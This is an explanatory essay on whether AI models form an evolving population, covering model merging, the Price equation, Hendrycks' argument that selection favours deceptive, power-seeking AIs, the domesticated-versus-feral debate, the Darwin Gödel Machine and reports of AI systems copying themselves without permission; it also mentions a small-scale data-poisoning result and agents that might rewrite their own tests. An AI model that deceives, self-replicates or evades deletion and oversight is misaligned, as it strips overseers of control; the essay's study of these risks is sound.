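A model can also have more than one parent. In *merging*, developers combine the weights of several trained models, most simply by averaging them. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) uses the mathematics of population genetics to compare merging to sexual reproduction. The paper is a preprint by one biologist, who discloses that Anthropic's Claude models wrote the code and the first draft under his direction.

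In a species without sex, two useful mutations that arise in different individuals cannot combine in one descendant. Sex can combine them, which speeds up adaptation. This is called the Fisher–Muller effect. Gilestro looked for it in small language models by training three specialists from the same base model and merging them. One specialist was trained on list puzzles, one on string puzzles and one on arithmetic. On easy tasks, the merged model answered 65 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 59 per cent for the best specialist.

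On harder tasks, with a larger base model, averaging scored 41 per cent, the same as the best specialist, because it diluted what each specialist had learned. Fleeming Jenkin raised a similar problem against Darwin in 1867, arguing that if offspring were averages of their parents, a rare advantage would halve at every cross and soon disappear. Gilestro got 50 per cent by keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one. He treats this as a better way of combining parents, but the result seems more like a group of models working together than a single offspring.

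Merging models goes wrong when the parents have learned conflicting conventions. If one parent answers two-way questions with "yes" or "no" and the other with "1" or "2", the merged model must break at least one parent's convention. In small image classifiers, the merged model's accuracy fell from 97 to 3 per cent as the share of conflicting labels rose. Training the parents separately for a long time did no harm when there were no such conflicts. Gilestro likens conflicting conventions to two alleles at one locus, because a model can hold only one of them. If he is right, conventions are a better unit than whole files for counting frequencies among models, though they don't provide a common denominator for models and people.

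His longest experiment with language models followed three lineages for six generations. Each child started with its parent's training, learned one new skill and practised the old ones. A child could therefore inherit what its parent had learned. This is the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which Lamarck proposed and biologists rejected. Lineages that had to merge with a contemporary in every generation fell from 65 to 27 per cent accuracy. Those that never merged reached 80 per cent, and those that could refuse a bad merge reached 79. Merging sped up learning at first but brought no lasting gain. The models were small and each set-up was run three times, so the figures may not hold for larger models.

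### Do AI systems have heritable variation?

Kruijssen (2026) argues in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* that heritable variation "is not naturally present in modern AI systems", mainly because many models are single entities that cannot generate variation by themselves, and because training several models on the same data towards the same goal tends to make them more alike. He adds that models do not usually have offspring by combining their weights, though he mentions exceptions.

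His remedy is to keep a swarm of models and repeatedly alter their weights at random. These alterations make the models worse on average, but if the problem changes unpredictably, some member of the swarm may happen to suit the new conditions. In his tests on simple artificial problems, the altered swarm contained the best model after about 80 per cent of the changes to the problem.

Kruijssen's claim is convincing for a single model during a single course of training, but less so for models in general. The ten ancestors that Falk and colleagues trained had the same design and were trained on the same pictures, yet they ended up far apart, and their descendants stayed close to them. Developers on Hugging Face add further variation whenever they fine-tune one model for different purposes. Models can inherit this variation even if one considers it unnatural because people produce it.

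Kruijssen also explains "heritable" as "persistent", but a weightlifter's muscles persist without being heritable. Similarly, if the models in a swarm kept their random changes but were never copied, the variation would persist but would not be inherited.

### Code, training data and prompts

Weights fit into an *architecture*, the arrangement of layers and connections defined in a network's code. Developers copy code exactly and then edit it, so each edit is a mutation. Designs can spread between models that have no weights in common. Falk and colleagues note, for example, that the transformer is now a leading design for both language and images. Architecture also limits which weights a child can use. When Falk and colleagues moved their networks from a task with 1,000 categories to one with 100, they had to replace the final part of each network.

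But a model and its successor both come from code that programmers maintain, much as the posters come from the master file. Damage to one model doesn't change that code, so the line of descent runs from one version of the code to the next rather than from one model to the next.

Training data are usually more like a shared environment than an inheritance. Two models trained on the same web pages will resemble each other, but altering one model does not alter the pages. The collection of pages has its own lineage, because developers copy it exactly and then add, remove or filter documents. Even a small change to the collection can matter. Gilestro cites an experiment in which about 250 documents were enough to give a rare behaviour to models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the largest models were trained on twenty times more data than the smallest.

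A *prompt* is text that a model receives when someone uses it, such as standing instructions for a shop's chatbot to be polite and decline medical questions. Developers copy prompts letter for letter, and a change of wording is a mutation. Prompts have unlimited heredity because the number of possible texts has no practical limit. If the shop switches to another company's model and keeps the instructions, the new chatbot may inherit the old one's behavior without any of its weights. It may also follow the same instructions differently, which is the difficulty Griesemer raised about blueprints.

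### Training on another model's output

Developers often use text or images from one model to train another. Gilestro reports that models produced over 98 per cent of the data in some documented alignment pipelines, the stages of training that shape how a model responds. The comparison with the sun fails here because a different parent model would have produced different data.

The child receives a sample of the parent's behaviour, and the copy is imperfect. If the parent has learned 1,000 facts and the sample contains 200 statements, most of the facts will be missing, and a child trained only on that sample won't learn them. Mutations in this kind of inheritance are omissions from the sample and distortions introduced when the child learns from it.

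Gilestro shows that the simplest version of this process is mathematically identical to genetic drift. He measures diversity as the chance that two items, drawn at random, differ. If each generation learns from *n* samples of its parent's output, the expected diversity after *t* generations is

original diversity × (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

With 200 samples, half of the diversity is lost after about 138 generations. Real networks can lose it more slowly if they assign probability to items absent from their training data, or faster if they favour the most common items. Gilestro trained an image generator on thirty kinds of handwritten digit, then trained each successor only on its predecessor's images. Within fifteen generations, all thirty kinds had collapsed into one blurred shape. Making real digits 10 per cent of the training data preserved all thirty kinds.

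In the mathematical model, real data act like immigrants to an island, and their number matters more than their share. When *m* real examples enter each generation and are a small minority of the training set, diversity settles at about 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of the diversity in the real data. One example keeps two-thirds and ten keep 95 per cent, whether the rest of the training set has 200 items or two million. Rare items contribute little to this measure, so they can be missing even when diversity is high. If an item appears once in 10,000 real examples, a generation that receives 10,000 real examples has only a 63 per cent chance of including it.

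### A flagship trained from scratch

Suppose a company retires its best model, A, and trains a successor, B, with most of the same training data, code and engineers. B starts from random weights, so it inherits none of A's weights. The company will probably present B as the next generation of A.

If descent is traced through weights, B is no more a descendant of A than a rival's model would be. Yet A and B may behave very similarly. Gilestro averaged two networks that had learned the same task from different random starts, and the average did slightly worse than either. Once he had matched up their equivalent parts, this gap almost disappeared, which suggests that both networks had found much the same solution but numbered its parts differently. Such similarity can come from learning the same task, whereas B would descend from A only if some of A's weights were used to make it.

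Whether B inherits anything from A depends on how the company uses A. If A's answers form part of B's training data, B inherits from A, because a change in A would have changed B. The experiment with 250 documents suggests that a very small share of the data might be enough to pass on a habit, although researchers chose those documents for their effect and ordinary output may have less effect. A could also have written some of B's code, or the engineers could have learned from A's failures what to avoid, in which case the information passed through human culture. If the company instead trained B on the output of a competitor's model, B would inherit behaviour from that model and perhaps nothing from A.

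Even if B takes nothing from A, it still has a line of descent. The company's code, data and know-how form a recipe that its staff copy and revise. On this view, training is like the growth of a body, and A and B grew from successive versions of the recipe. This is a real lineage, because the recipe is copied faithfully and can vary widely. But A carries no copy of the recipe and could not pass it on. The heritable information is in files and skills that people maintain, so A is more like an earlier relative of B than its parent.

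## Whether AI systems form an evolving population

AI systems can inherit from one another, but inheritance does not guarantee evolution by natural selection. If all copies of a model are identical, or if their differences don't affect which ones people copy next, the family tree can keep growing without selection.

### Lewontin's conditions

The best-known test comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who gave three conditions for natural selection in 1970. *The Selfish Machine*, which the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich published in 2025, treats them as a minimal definition:

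1. Individuals in a population differ in body or behaviour.
2. Individuals with different characteristics survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Fitness is heritable, so parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that do the same.

In a hypothetical field of 100 sunflowers, half have thick stems and half have thin ones. Wind flattens some of the thin-stemmed plants before they seed, so each thick-stemmed plant leaves ten seedlings on average and each thin-stemmed plant leaves five. If seedlings inherit their stem thickness, the share of thick-stemmed plants will rise from a half to two-thirds. But if stems grow thick only where the soil is rich, and half the seeds land on rich soil, the next generation will again be half thick-stemmed and half thin-stemmed. The wind does the same damage in both cases, but without heredity it has no lasting effect on the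 mix of stems in the population.

Lewontin's conditions don't require DNA or any particular source of variation. They apply whether or not someone does the selecting, so they cover breeding as well as selection in the wild. Under the frequency definition, a population that doesn't meet them can still evolve through drift.

The models on Hugging Face clearly vary, and Laufer and colleagues found family resemblances in their records. They also differ in how many offspring they leave, since most of Granite 3.1's children have none. It is harder to tell whether that success is heritable. A model might attract developers because it writes good code, and its children might inherit that ability and attract developers too. But if a model attracts developers because a famous company released it, a child released by an unknown hobbyist would not have that advantage. Resemblance in licences or languages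 doesn't show whether success is inherited. A better test would be whether models with many children tend to have children that also have many.

### More and less Darwinian populations

Many things meet Lewontin's conditions to some degree. Products on a market vary, descend from earlier products and sell at different rates. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore asked how Darwinian a population is, and compared populations on several parameters. *The Selfish Machine* picks out these:

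- *Fidelity of heredity* is how closely offspring match their parents. It should be high but not perfect, because perfect copying supplies nothing new to select. When cells copy DNA, they initially make about one error per 100,000 letters, and then correct at least 99 per cent of the errors.
- *Supply of variation* is how many new types arise, for example through mutation and sex.
- *Smoothness of the fitness landscape* is how far small changes in design produce small changes in fitness. A rabbit with slightly longer ears will do about as well as other rabbits, whereas one wrong character can stop a computer program from running.
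- *Dependence on intrinsic features* is how far success comes from an individual's own characteristics. A tree that escapes lightning because it stands in a valley owes its survival to its position.
- *Reproductive specialisation* is how far certain parts do all the reproducing, as eggs and sperm do in animals.

Some populations are marginal cases. Empires grow at different rates but have no clear moments of reproduction, and most computer viruses reproduce but do not vary. Boudry and Friederich also consider how much characteristics pass from parent to offspring rather than between contemporaries, and how much intelligent agents direct the process. They regard this intelligent direction as the most important difference between AI and typical Darwinian evolution.

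Bacteria, dogs of a single breed and today's commercial AI models compare roughly as follows:

| | Bacteria | Dogs of one breed | Commercial AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity | High | High, but each puppy mixes two parents | Almost perfect for copied weights, much lower for models trained from scratch |
| Supply of variation | High, from mutation and gene transfer | Moderate, mostly from sex | High, mostly from developers' changes |
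| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | Fairly high | Fairly high | Mixed, since fine-tuning makes small changes and new designs make leaps |
| Dependence on intrinsic features | High | High, as the breeder judges them | Mixed, since price and marketing matter too |
| Reproductive specialisation | Low | High | High |
| Inheritance from parents only | Mostly, though genes often pass sideways | Yes | No |
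| Direction by intelligent agents | Low | High for selection, low for variation | High for both |

A population can score low on one parameter and still evolve by natural selection. Every bacterium can divide, so bacteria have no reproductive specialisation, yet their resistance to antibiotics is one of the clearest examples of natural selection.

Commercial models score high for reproductive specialisation because a company can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once, but its developers make the next version from a stored master file. The copies that talk to customers are a little like the cells in a dog's ear, which work for the body but do not produce offspring.

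There is no agreement on how much each parameter should count, so the columns can't be added up into a total score. Commercial models look most Darwinian when developers copy and fine-tune existing model weights, and least so when a company trains a new flagship model from scratch.

### Does the market already select among AIs?

Under pressure from rivals, companies choose which AI systems to develop further and which to retire. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI development meets all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and that such selection may come to dominate the process. He expects variation because users will adapt AIs to different jobs. Developers copy, modify and imitate earlier systems, which gives some continuity between generations. Systems that are accurate or efficient, or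 that merely appear useful, will spread further than others.

Web browsers are one of his examples. Google's Chrome attracted users with features such as tabbed browsing, while Internet Explorer became known as slow and insecure. Microsoft eventually released the last version of Explorer and moved to a new browser, Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. But Microsoft had kept Explorer common for years by preventing users from removing it, which shows that commercial success depends only partly on a product's own features.

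Hendrycks then argues that selection will favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs whose behaviour spreads their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents only that they must not get caught breaking it. Hendrycks expects the second company's agents to do better in general, because they have more options, and competitors to copy them. Over many generations, he argues, choices like this would favour agents that deceive people and seek power, even if nobody wanted them.

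The argument needs some form of heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention. He says retention occurs even when developers train a model from scratch, because they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments, which shape the model as surroundings shape a person. But models that are similar for this reason are more like plants grown in the same conditions than like parent and offspring.

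He also says that retention doesn't require reproduction, and appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a characteristic changes:

change in average *z* = cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w* + average of (*w* × Δ*z*) / average *w*.

Here *z* is the characteristic, *w* is an individual's fitness, and Δ*z* is the average difference in *z* between its offspring and itself. The covariance, cov(*w*, *z*), measures how strongly *w* and *z* rise together. The first term gives the effect of selection, and the second gives the effect of changes during copying.

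Suppose half of a set of chatbots answer in 100 words and half in 200. People make one copy of each brief chatbot and three of each wordy one, then retire the originals. If the copies are exact, the average answer grows from 150 words to 175. The selection part is 25 and the copying part is zero. Now suppose instead that half the copies of each kind are brief and half are wordy, so copies don't resemble their parents. The selection part is still 25, but the copying part is −25, so the average stays at 150.

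The equation is correct in both cases, even though the second has no heredity. It requires only that each later chatbot be linked to an earlier one, so it can't show that AI systems inherit enough for selection to shape them. Hendrycks doesn't need the equation for copied weights, since the copies plainly resemble the originals, but for models trained from scratch he needs evidence that something passes from one model to the next.

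### Domesticated and feral AI

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that this should lead to selfish AIs. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and say that animals go feral when they escape that control. House cats are a borderline case because most of them choose their own mates. By analogy, AI is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it copies itself outside human control. Boudry and Friederich consider current AI systems firmly domesticated, pointing out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild.

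They accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. His premise uses the minimal definition, which includes breeding, but his examples of selfishness are all animals that nobody bred: lions that kill other males' cubs, cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young, and a parasite that drives ants up blades of grass, where grazing animals eat them. Breeders of many kinds of dog, by contrast, have killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, which has made the dogs meek and obedient. This is a strong objection, because whether selection leads to selfishness depends on what the selectors favour.

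Domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill while keeping full control of their reproduction.

A defender of Hendrycks can reply that each company may plan its own products but nobody plans the market. Boudry and Friederich answer with examples from aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite competition. Airlines that neglect safety can lose passengers and face lawsuits. Boudry and Friederich cite Pan Am, whose security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. These cases show that competition can reward safety, but a plane crash is obvious, whereas an AI's dangerous tendencies may stay hidden until long after customers have bought it. Boudry and Friederich recognise this problem but reply that breeders worked for centuries without knowing about genes, although crops such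 as potatoes sometimes turned poisonous.

They also argue that AI systems could escape human control without undergoing blind selection, because intelligent machines might plan their successors at least as carefully as people do. This is plausible for a single AI, or for several that agree on a plan. But if many AIs design their successors separately, selection can still occur between their lineages. If one AI makes ten copies and another makes a thousand, the second lineage will become more common, whether or not either AI planned the overall result.

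### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, an article in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They use "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves evolve. According to the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, in a "breeder" scenario people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, while in an "ecosystem" scenario selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They also suggest that evolvable AI could bring a new major evolutionary transition, which *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* also considers.

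The distinction combines the questions of who sets fitness and who controls copying. Two computer systems, built more than thirty years apart, show how the two questions are connected.

#### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray describes Tierra, a virtual computer that ran as a program on a real one. He wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and placed it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions, or 750 such programs. Random errors in the memory produced variation. Almost any random change to ordinary machine code produces a program that doesn't work, so Ray designed a language that had only 32 instructions and tolerated errors. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, this made the fitness landscape smoother.

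The programs competed for memory and processor time. Ars Electronica, an arts organisation, reports that faster-copying variants became more common and that tens of thousands of types evolved from the single ancestor. Parasites soon appeared among them. These had lost much of the ancestor's code and couldn't copy themselves alone. Programs resistant to the parasites then spread, according to a summary from Stanford University.

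Ray didn't choose which programs survived, but he influenced the outcome. An article in the University of Delaware Messenger describes a "reaper" he built into the system to delete the oldest programs or those that had made the most errors. He therefore set the conditions for survival, as climate does for plants, but a program's success also depended on its neighbours. A parasite could do well among many hosts but fail once resistant programs replaced them.

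Ray explains why control of copying and control of fitness tend to go together. In most simulations of evolution, the digital organisms are passive records and the software must select which to copy, so someone has to write the criteria in advance. Programs that copy themselves can succeed in ways that nobody anticipated.

Tierra's programs reproduced without human control, but they could run only on a virtual computer and were just data on any other. Ray kept them there partly because evolving programs that could run on real machines might have become viruses that were hard to eradicate.

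#### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and repair software. The system is named after Darwin and the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes changes and tests the results.

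It starts with one agent and repeats the following steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high test scores are more likely to become parents, but those that already have many children are less likely to.
2. The parent examines the record of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the resulting child on programming problems.
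4. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

Under this rule, an agent that solves 40 per cent of the problems and has four children is about as likely to be chosen as a parent as one that solves 20 per cent and has two. The rule keeps a single successful agent from producing nearly all the offspring. Every agent in the archive has some chance of being chosen, so a mediocre one can contribute a useful feature many rounds later.

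After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The system did better than versions without self-modification and versions without the archive. The agents inherited code for using tools and organising their work, but the weights of the underlying language models never changed.

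This is heritable variation with differences in fitness, so it meets Lewontin's conditions. Müller and colleagues see the system as moving towards an ecosystem scenario, because it explores without a fixed end point and improves its own ability to write code. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, disagrees, because people chose the tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. Boudry's argument is stronger, because the agents write their children's code but can't alter the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive, which Zhang and colleagues fixed in advance. The comparison with breeding is imperfect, since crops don't propose their own improvements, but that difference concerns the source of variation and not the control of reproduction.

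Newer systems have changed other parts of the procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of whole branches of the family tree. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the procedure for making modifications in Hyperagents can itself be modified. An agent that can rewrite how it changes its code has more influence over variation, but that alone doesn't give it control over which agents reproduce. A system that could rewrite its own tests or obtain more computers for its copies would be a clearer step towards ferality.

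### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dogs assumes that breeders stay in charge. Müller and colleagues doubt that this will hold for AI. Their reasoning is explained in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Animal breeders mostly select characteristics that don't affect their control over reproduction. For example, breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at opening gates. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might also make a system better at deceiving people and escaping their control. If so, a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem scenario without any change in the breeders' aims.

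Boudry replies that greater ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. Developers have improved chess programs for decades, and programs that beat every grandmaster are no harder to switch off than their predecessors. This shows that ability at one task can grow without any such desire. But *The Selfish Machine* itself notes that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it interacts with the world, and predicts that developers will build AI systems that do. Müller and colleagues are worried about systems of that kind, so chess programs are weak evidence about whether those systems would want to escape.

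Müller and colleagues also object that nobody centrally controls models whose weights are public. A company may select for docility, but users can select for other traits, such as the ability to hold people's attention or evade filters. Boudry answers that this is breeding with many breeders. Medieval farmers had no central programme for crops or dogs either, and their different preferences produced a variety of breeds. If a company selects an AI for being addictive, he says, the harm comes from human intentions, as with cigarettes.

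That answer works when people know what they are selecting, but people can control copying without controlling what evolves. A spammer might release 1,000 slightly different automated accounts each week, wait for a website to delete most of them, and copy the survivors. The spammer controls all the copying, so the accounts are domesticated. But the website's filters determine which accounts survive, and the spammer may not know why. The accounts could become very good at evading the filters without anyone designing or even noticing the traits responsible.

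Both sides agree that feral AI would be hard to remove. Any imperfect attempt at control favours the copies best able to escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a clean-up program deletes 99 per cent of ordinary copies but only 90 per cent of an evasive type, which starts as one copy in 1,000. Each clean-up raises the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies tenfold. If the survivors multiply and pass on their type, evasive copies will make up about half of the population after three rounds. Perfect control would leave no survivors, but Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), an essay by Boudry, points out that smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated.

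Boudry still doubts that feral AI would be catastrophic. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side has won for good after decades, and he expects well-behaved AI systems to help the defenders. The comparison is reassuring only if feral AI improves slowly enough for defenders to respond. Boudry accepts that faster improvement could change the outcome, but he considers improvement that fast very implausible.

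### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry repeated his case in a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, calling the original paper's account of how close the danger is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*.

They argue that breeding can go wrong even while people remain in control, because developers can test complex systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. Arithmetic supports the point about rare failures. If a system fails disastrously in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing. At a million conversations a day, users would meet about ten such failures daily. But the same risk applies to any complex product, including one that didn't evolve.

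Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. This may justify regulation, but it is not evidence that an ecosystem scenario is near. The two sides disagree less about the facts than the titles of their papers suggest. Boudry supports a ban on AI agents that replicate themselves in the wild and thinks some will probably appear eventually, while Müller and colleagues write that evolvable AI "may just be at the first steps".

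In another letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest that regulators check deployed systems for five properties:

- they can create new instances of themselves without help;
- something heritable persists, such as prompts, memories, tools or code;
- there is a source of variation, such as fine-tuning or self-modification;
- rewards, tests, popularity or other pressures select among the variants;
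- the system has access to an outside environment, such as the web, cloud computers or robots.

The list turns a dispute about analogies into questions that an inspector could answer. It shouldn't be used as a test for feral AI, though, because its fourth item counts both a developer's tests and a struggle to evade deletion as selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, has heritable code, variation and selection, but people run the procedure that creates new agents. Zhang and colleagues also kept the experiments in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment.

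### Self-copying

Müller and colleagues also point to reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions or permission. These reports would matter most for whether AI can become feral, because they concern control over copying. They don't by themselves show heredity with selection. If a model makes 100 exact copies of itself, the copies carry its weights but have no differences for selection to act on. The same is true of most computer viruses, which Ray had already distinguished from evolving programs because they replicate but can't evolve.

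Evidence of selection would have to show that the copies differ, that they pass the differences on to their own copies, and that some of these differences affect how many copies they make. Boudry mentions that some viruses mutate their own code, so software in the wild could vary. But Müller and colleagues say that the reported self-copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution". They think it could make an ecosystem scenario possible, which is a reasonable concern about the future.

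### What domestication changes

Some writers set a stricter condition than Lewontin did. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* holds that computers can't evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate "completely without human intervention" and keep getting better at it. That is a reasonable condition for succeeding humans, for the reason Butler gave in 1863, but it would be too strict a condition for evolving at all. Few would deny that maize has evolved, though it depends on people to remove and sow its seeds.

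Boudry and Friederich agree that human control makes no difference to whether Lewontin's conditions hold. It also makes no difference under the frequency definition, as in the example of the farmer's white hens. Suppose a company runs an old version of a chatbot on 500 servers and a new version on another 500. After comparing customers' complaints, its managers replace the old version with the new one on 400 servers, and the new version's share rises from 50 to 90 per cent. If the new version had copied itself onto those 400 servers without permission, its share would have risen just as much. The population evolves in both cases, but managers who count complaints will tend to favour polite chatbots, while unauthorised copying will favour chatbots that are good at getting onto servers.

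## Whether designed change counts as evolution

When managers choose which chatbot to copy, they change the mix of versions, but engineers create each new version because they expect it to work better. Many people therefore object to calling AI development evolution. Mutations in DNA occur whether or not they would help the organism. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that natural selection "has no vision, no foresight, no sight at all", whereas a watchmaker designs cogs and springs with a purpose in mind. Tyler quotes and disputes this passage in the essay *Evolution Sees!*.

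The objection has force because biologists use natural selection to explain why living things look designed when nobody designed them. If a company's new model writes better code because its engineers found a better way to train it, their work explains the improvement and may leave little for selection to explain.

### Dividing the credit

The Price equation, to which Hendrycks appealed, gives a way to calculate how much is left:

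Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

Here *z* is a model's score on a test, *w* is the number of successors it leaves, and the bars and E stand for averages. The first part is the selection term, and the second is the transmission term, which covers changes between parent and successor.

Suppose model A scores 10 and leaves one successor, while model B scores 20 and leaves three. The average score is 15 and the average number of successors is 2. The average of successors times score (*w* × *z*) is (10 + 60)/2, or 35. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 30, gives a covariance of 5, and dividing that by the average number of successors gives a selection term of 2.5. If the successors are exact copies, one scores 10 and three score 20, so the average rises to 17.5. If designers also add 8 points to every successor, the transmission term is 8 and the average reaches 25.5. Selection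 then accounts for 2.5 of the 10.5 points gained, or about a quarter.

The frequency definition counts both terms, as long as the successors can pass on what the designers added. New heritable variants have replaced old ones, and the definition doesn't depend on who made them. If we define evolution as change by natural selection, only the 2.5 points count.

The condition that the improvement be passed on matters because the transmission term covers everything other than selection, as Frank (2012) explains in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. For example, children who eat better than their parents did may grow taller with the same genes. Similarly, if a company moves its chatbots to faster computers and their scores rise by 8 points, the transmission term is still 8, but no heritable information has changed, so even the frequency definition doesn't count the rise as evolution.

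How much of the change is credited to selection also depends on which version of the equation is chosen. Suppose the designers add 8 points to each of B's successors and leave A's successor alone, as a company might if it concentrated on its most popular product. The average rises by 8.5 points, to 23.5. The equation above attributes 2.5 points to selection and 6 to transmission. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses another version, which takes the covariance between the number of successors and the successors' scores. It attributes 4.5 points to selection and 4 to the rest, so selection's share rises from 29 to 53 per cent.

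Frank thinks the usual version describes selection best in general, but in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) he accepts that the choice is partly a matter of preference. When developers put most of their effort into models that are already spreading, there may be no single right answer to how much of the progress comes from selection.

The equation also doesn't show why the designers succeeded or whether they will succeed again. Critics dismiss it as a tautology, comparing it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you have to score one goal more than your opponent. Frank replies that it is a tautology only in the sense that it rewrites the total change in a more useful form. He accepts that it can't follow a population through several rounds of selection without further assumptions. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation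 made clear*, likewise values it mainly as a general theory of selection rather than a means of prediction.

### How much selection can build

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responds to a claim that selection pressure is guaranteed when resources are limited and competing actors pass on their characteristics. He asks how much pressure these conditions produce and whether it can accumulate.

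In his example, a gene with a 3 per cent advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population. Another gene that depends on it can begin to spread only after that, so a complex organ requires copying that stays accurate for a very long time. DNA copying is accurate enough, with about one error per 100 million letters in each generation. Companies copy their traits far less accurately. A company may share some habits with the firm it split from, but if it hardly resembles its ancestor four generations earlier, the effects of selection can build up over no more than about four generations.

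Without inheritance, selection can't accumulate. George Price, who devised the Price equation, held that selection is distinct from heredity and can apply to inanimate objects, according to *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018). Stars that explode soon after forming, for example, are less likely to be in the sky when we look up, so in a sense the survivors have been selected. But, as Yudkowsky points out, a star that burns longer doesn't make later stars burn longer, and nobody expects to find organs inside stars that help them burn.

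He also compares how many bits of information selection and design supply. Removing half of the candidates supplies one bit, and keeping the best of 1,000 supplies about ten. An engineer can introduce a change that takes a thousand bits to describe, and whether the company then goes bankrupt adds only a few more. By this measure, nearly all of a complicated product's structure comes from its designers.

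Accurate copying is not enough either. Yudkowsky concludes that selection can build complex adaptations only if faithful inheritance, substantial variation and frequent births all persist through many rounds. He considers microscopic machines that copy themselves from encrypted instructions, so that changing one digit would scramble the whole plan. They could copy themselves through thousands of generations, but with almost no variation, selection would have almost nothing to act on. They might also run out of material and stop copying after a few generations.

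Model weights are copied faithfully enough for selection to work, but AI models have had few generations. The deepest family trees on Hugging Face have nearly 40. With a 3 per cent advantage per generation, a type of model would grow from one in 1,000 to only about three in 1,000 after 40 generations. But advantages among AI models can be much larger. A type that leaves twice as many copies as its rivals would go from one in 1,000 to half of the population in ten generations. Selection can therefore change which models are common very quickly, but in this example it supplies only about nine bits of information, far too few to specify how a model works.

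A few bits can still matter. One reader commented below the essay that a mutation might disable the off-switch of a self-copying machine, whose descendants would then multiply without limit. Another applied the frequency definition to companies and concluded that the population of companies evolves, because companies pass on employees, documents and software, which become more or less common. Yudkowsky can accept this and keep his argument, because he uses "an evolution" to mean a process that can build complex adaptations. The design objection is a strong account of where machines' complexity comes from, but it gives no reason to deny that machines evolve under the frequency definition.

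### Can evolution have foresight?

Tyler disputes the other half of the objection, that evolution is blind. In his account, evolution includes whatever does the varying and selecting. At first, neither variation nor selection involved foresight. Once animals had brains, females could use intelligence to choose mates, and their choices affected which genes survived. Engineers then brought intelligence into variation as well. On this view, an engineer's improvement to a model is an intelligent mutation and the decision to release it is intelligent selection, so both are part of evolution.

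The Price equation is consistent with this because it makes no assumption about where Δ*z* comes from. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* describes it as applying equally to genetics, learning and culture. A biologist who wants to exclude designed mutations has to add a requirement that mutations be undirected. That would be reasonable for a theory of how eyes arose without a designer, but it would also mean that a bacterial population wasn't evolving when an engineered gene spread through it.

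The claim that evolution as a whole has foresight is harder to accept. A process that contains intelligent animals need not be intelligent itself, just as a box of red toys need not be red. Tyler answers that combining many individuals' predictions usually gives a better prediction than any one of them makes alone. He adds that people who saw a meteorite approaching would put a large share of the planet's resources into defence. But a peahen who compares two tails isn't planning the peacocks of the distant future, and a company can plan its next model without foreseeing what decades of competition among all companies will produce. This foresight is real but short-term, which is probably enough to support Tyler's claim about mutations but not his claim about evolution in general.

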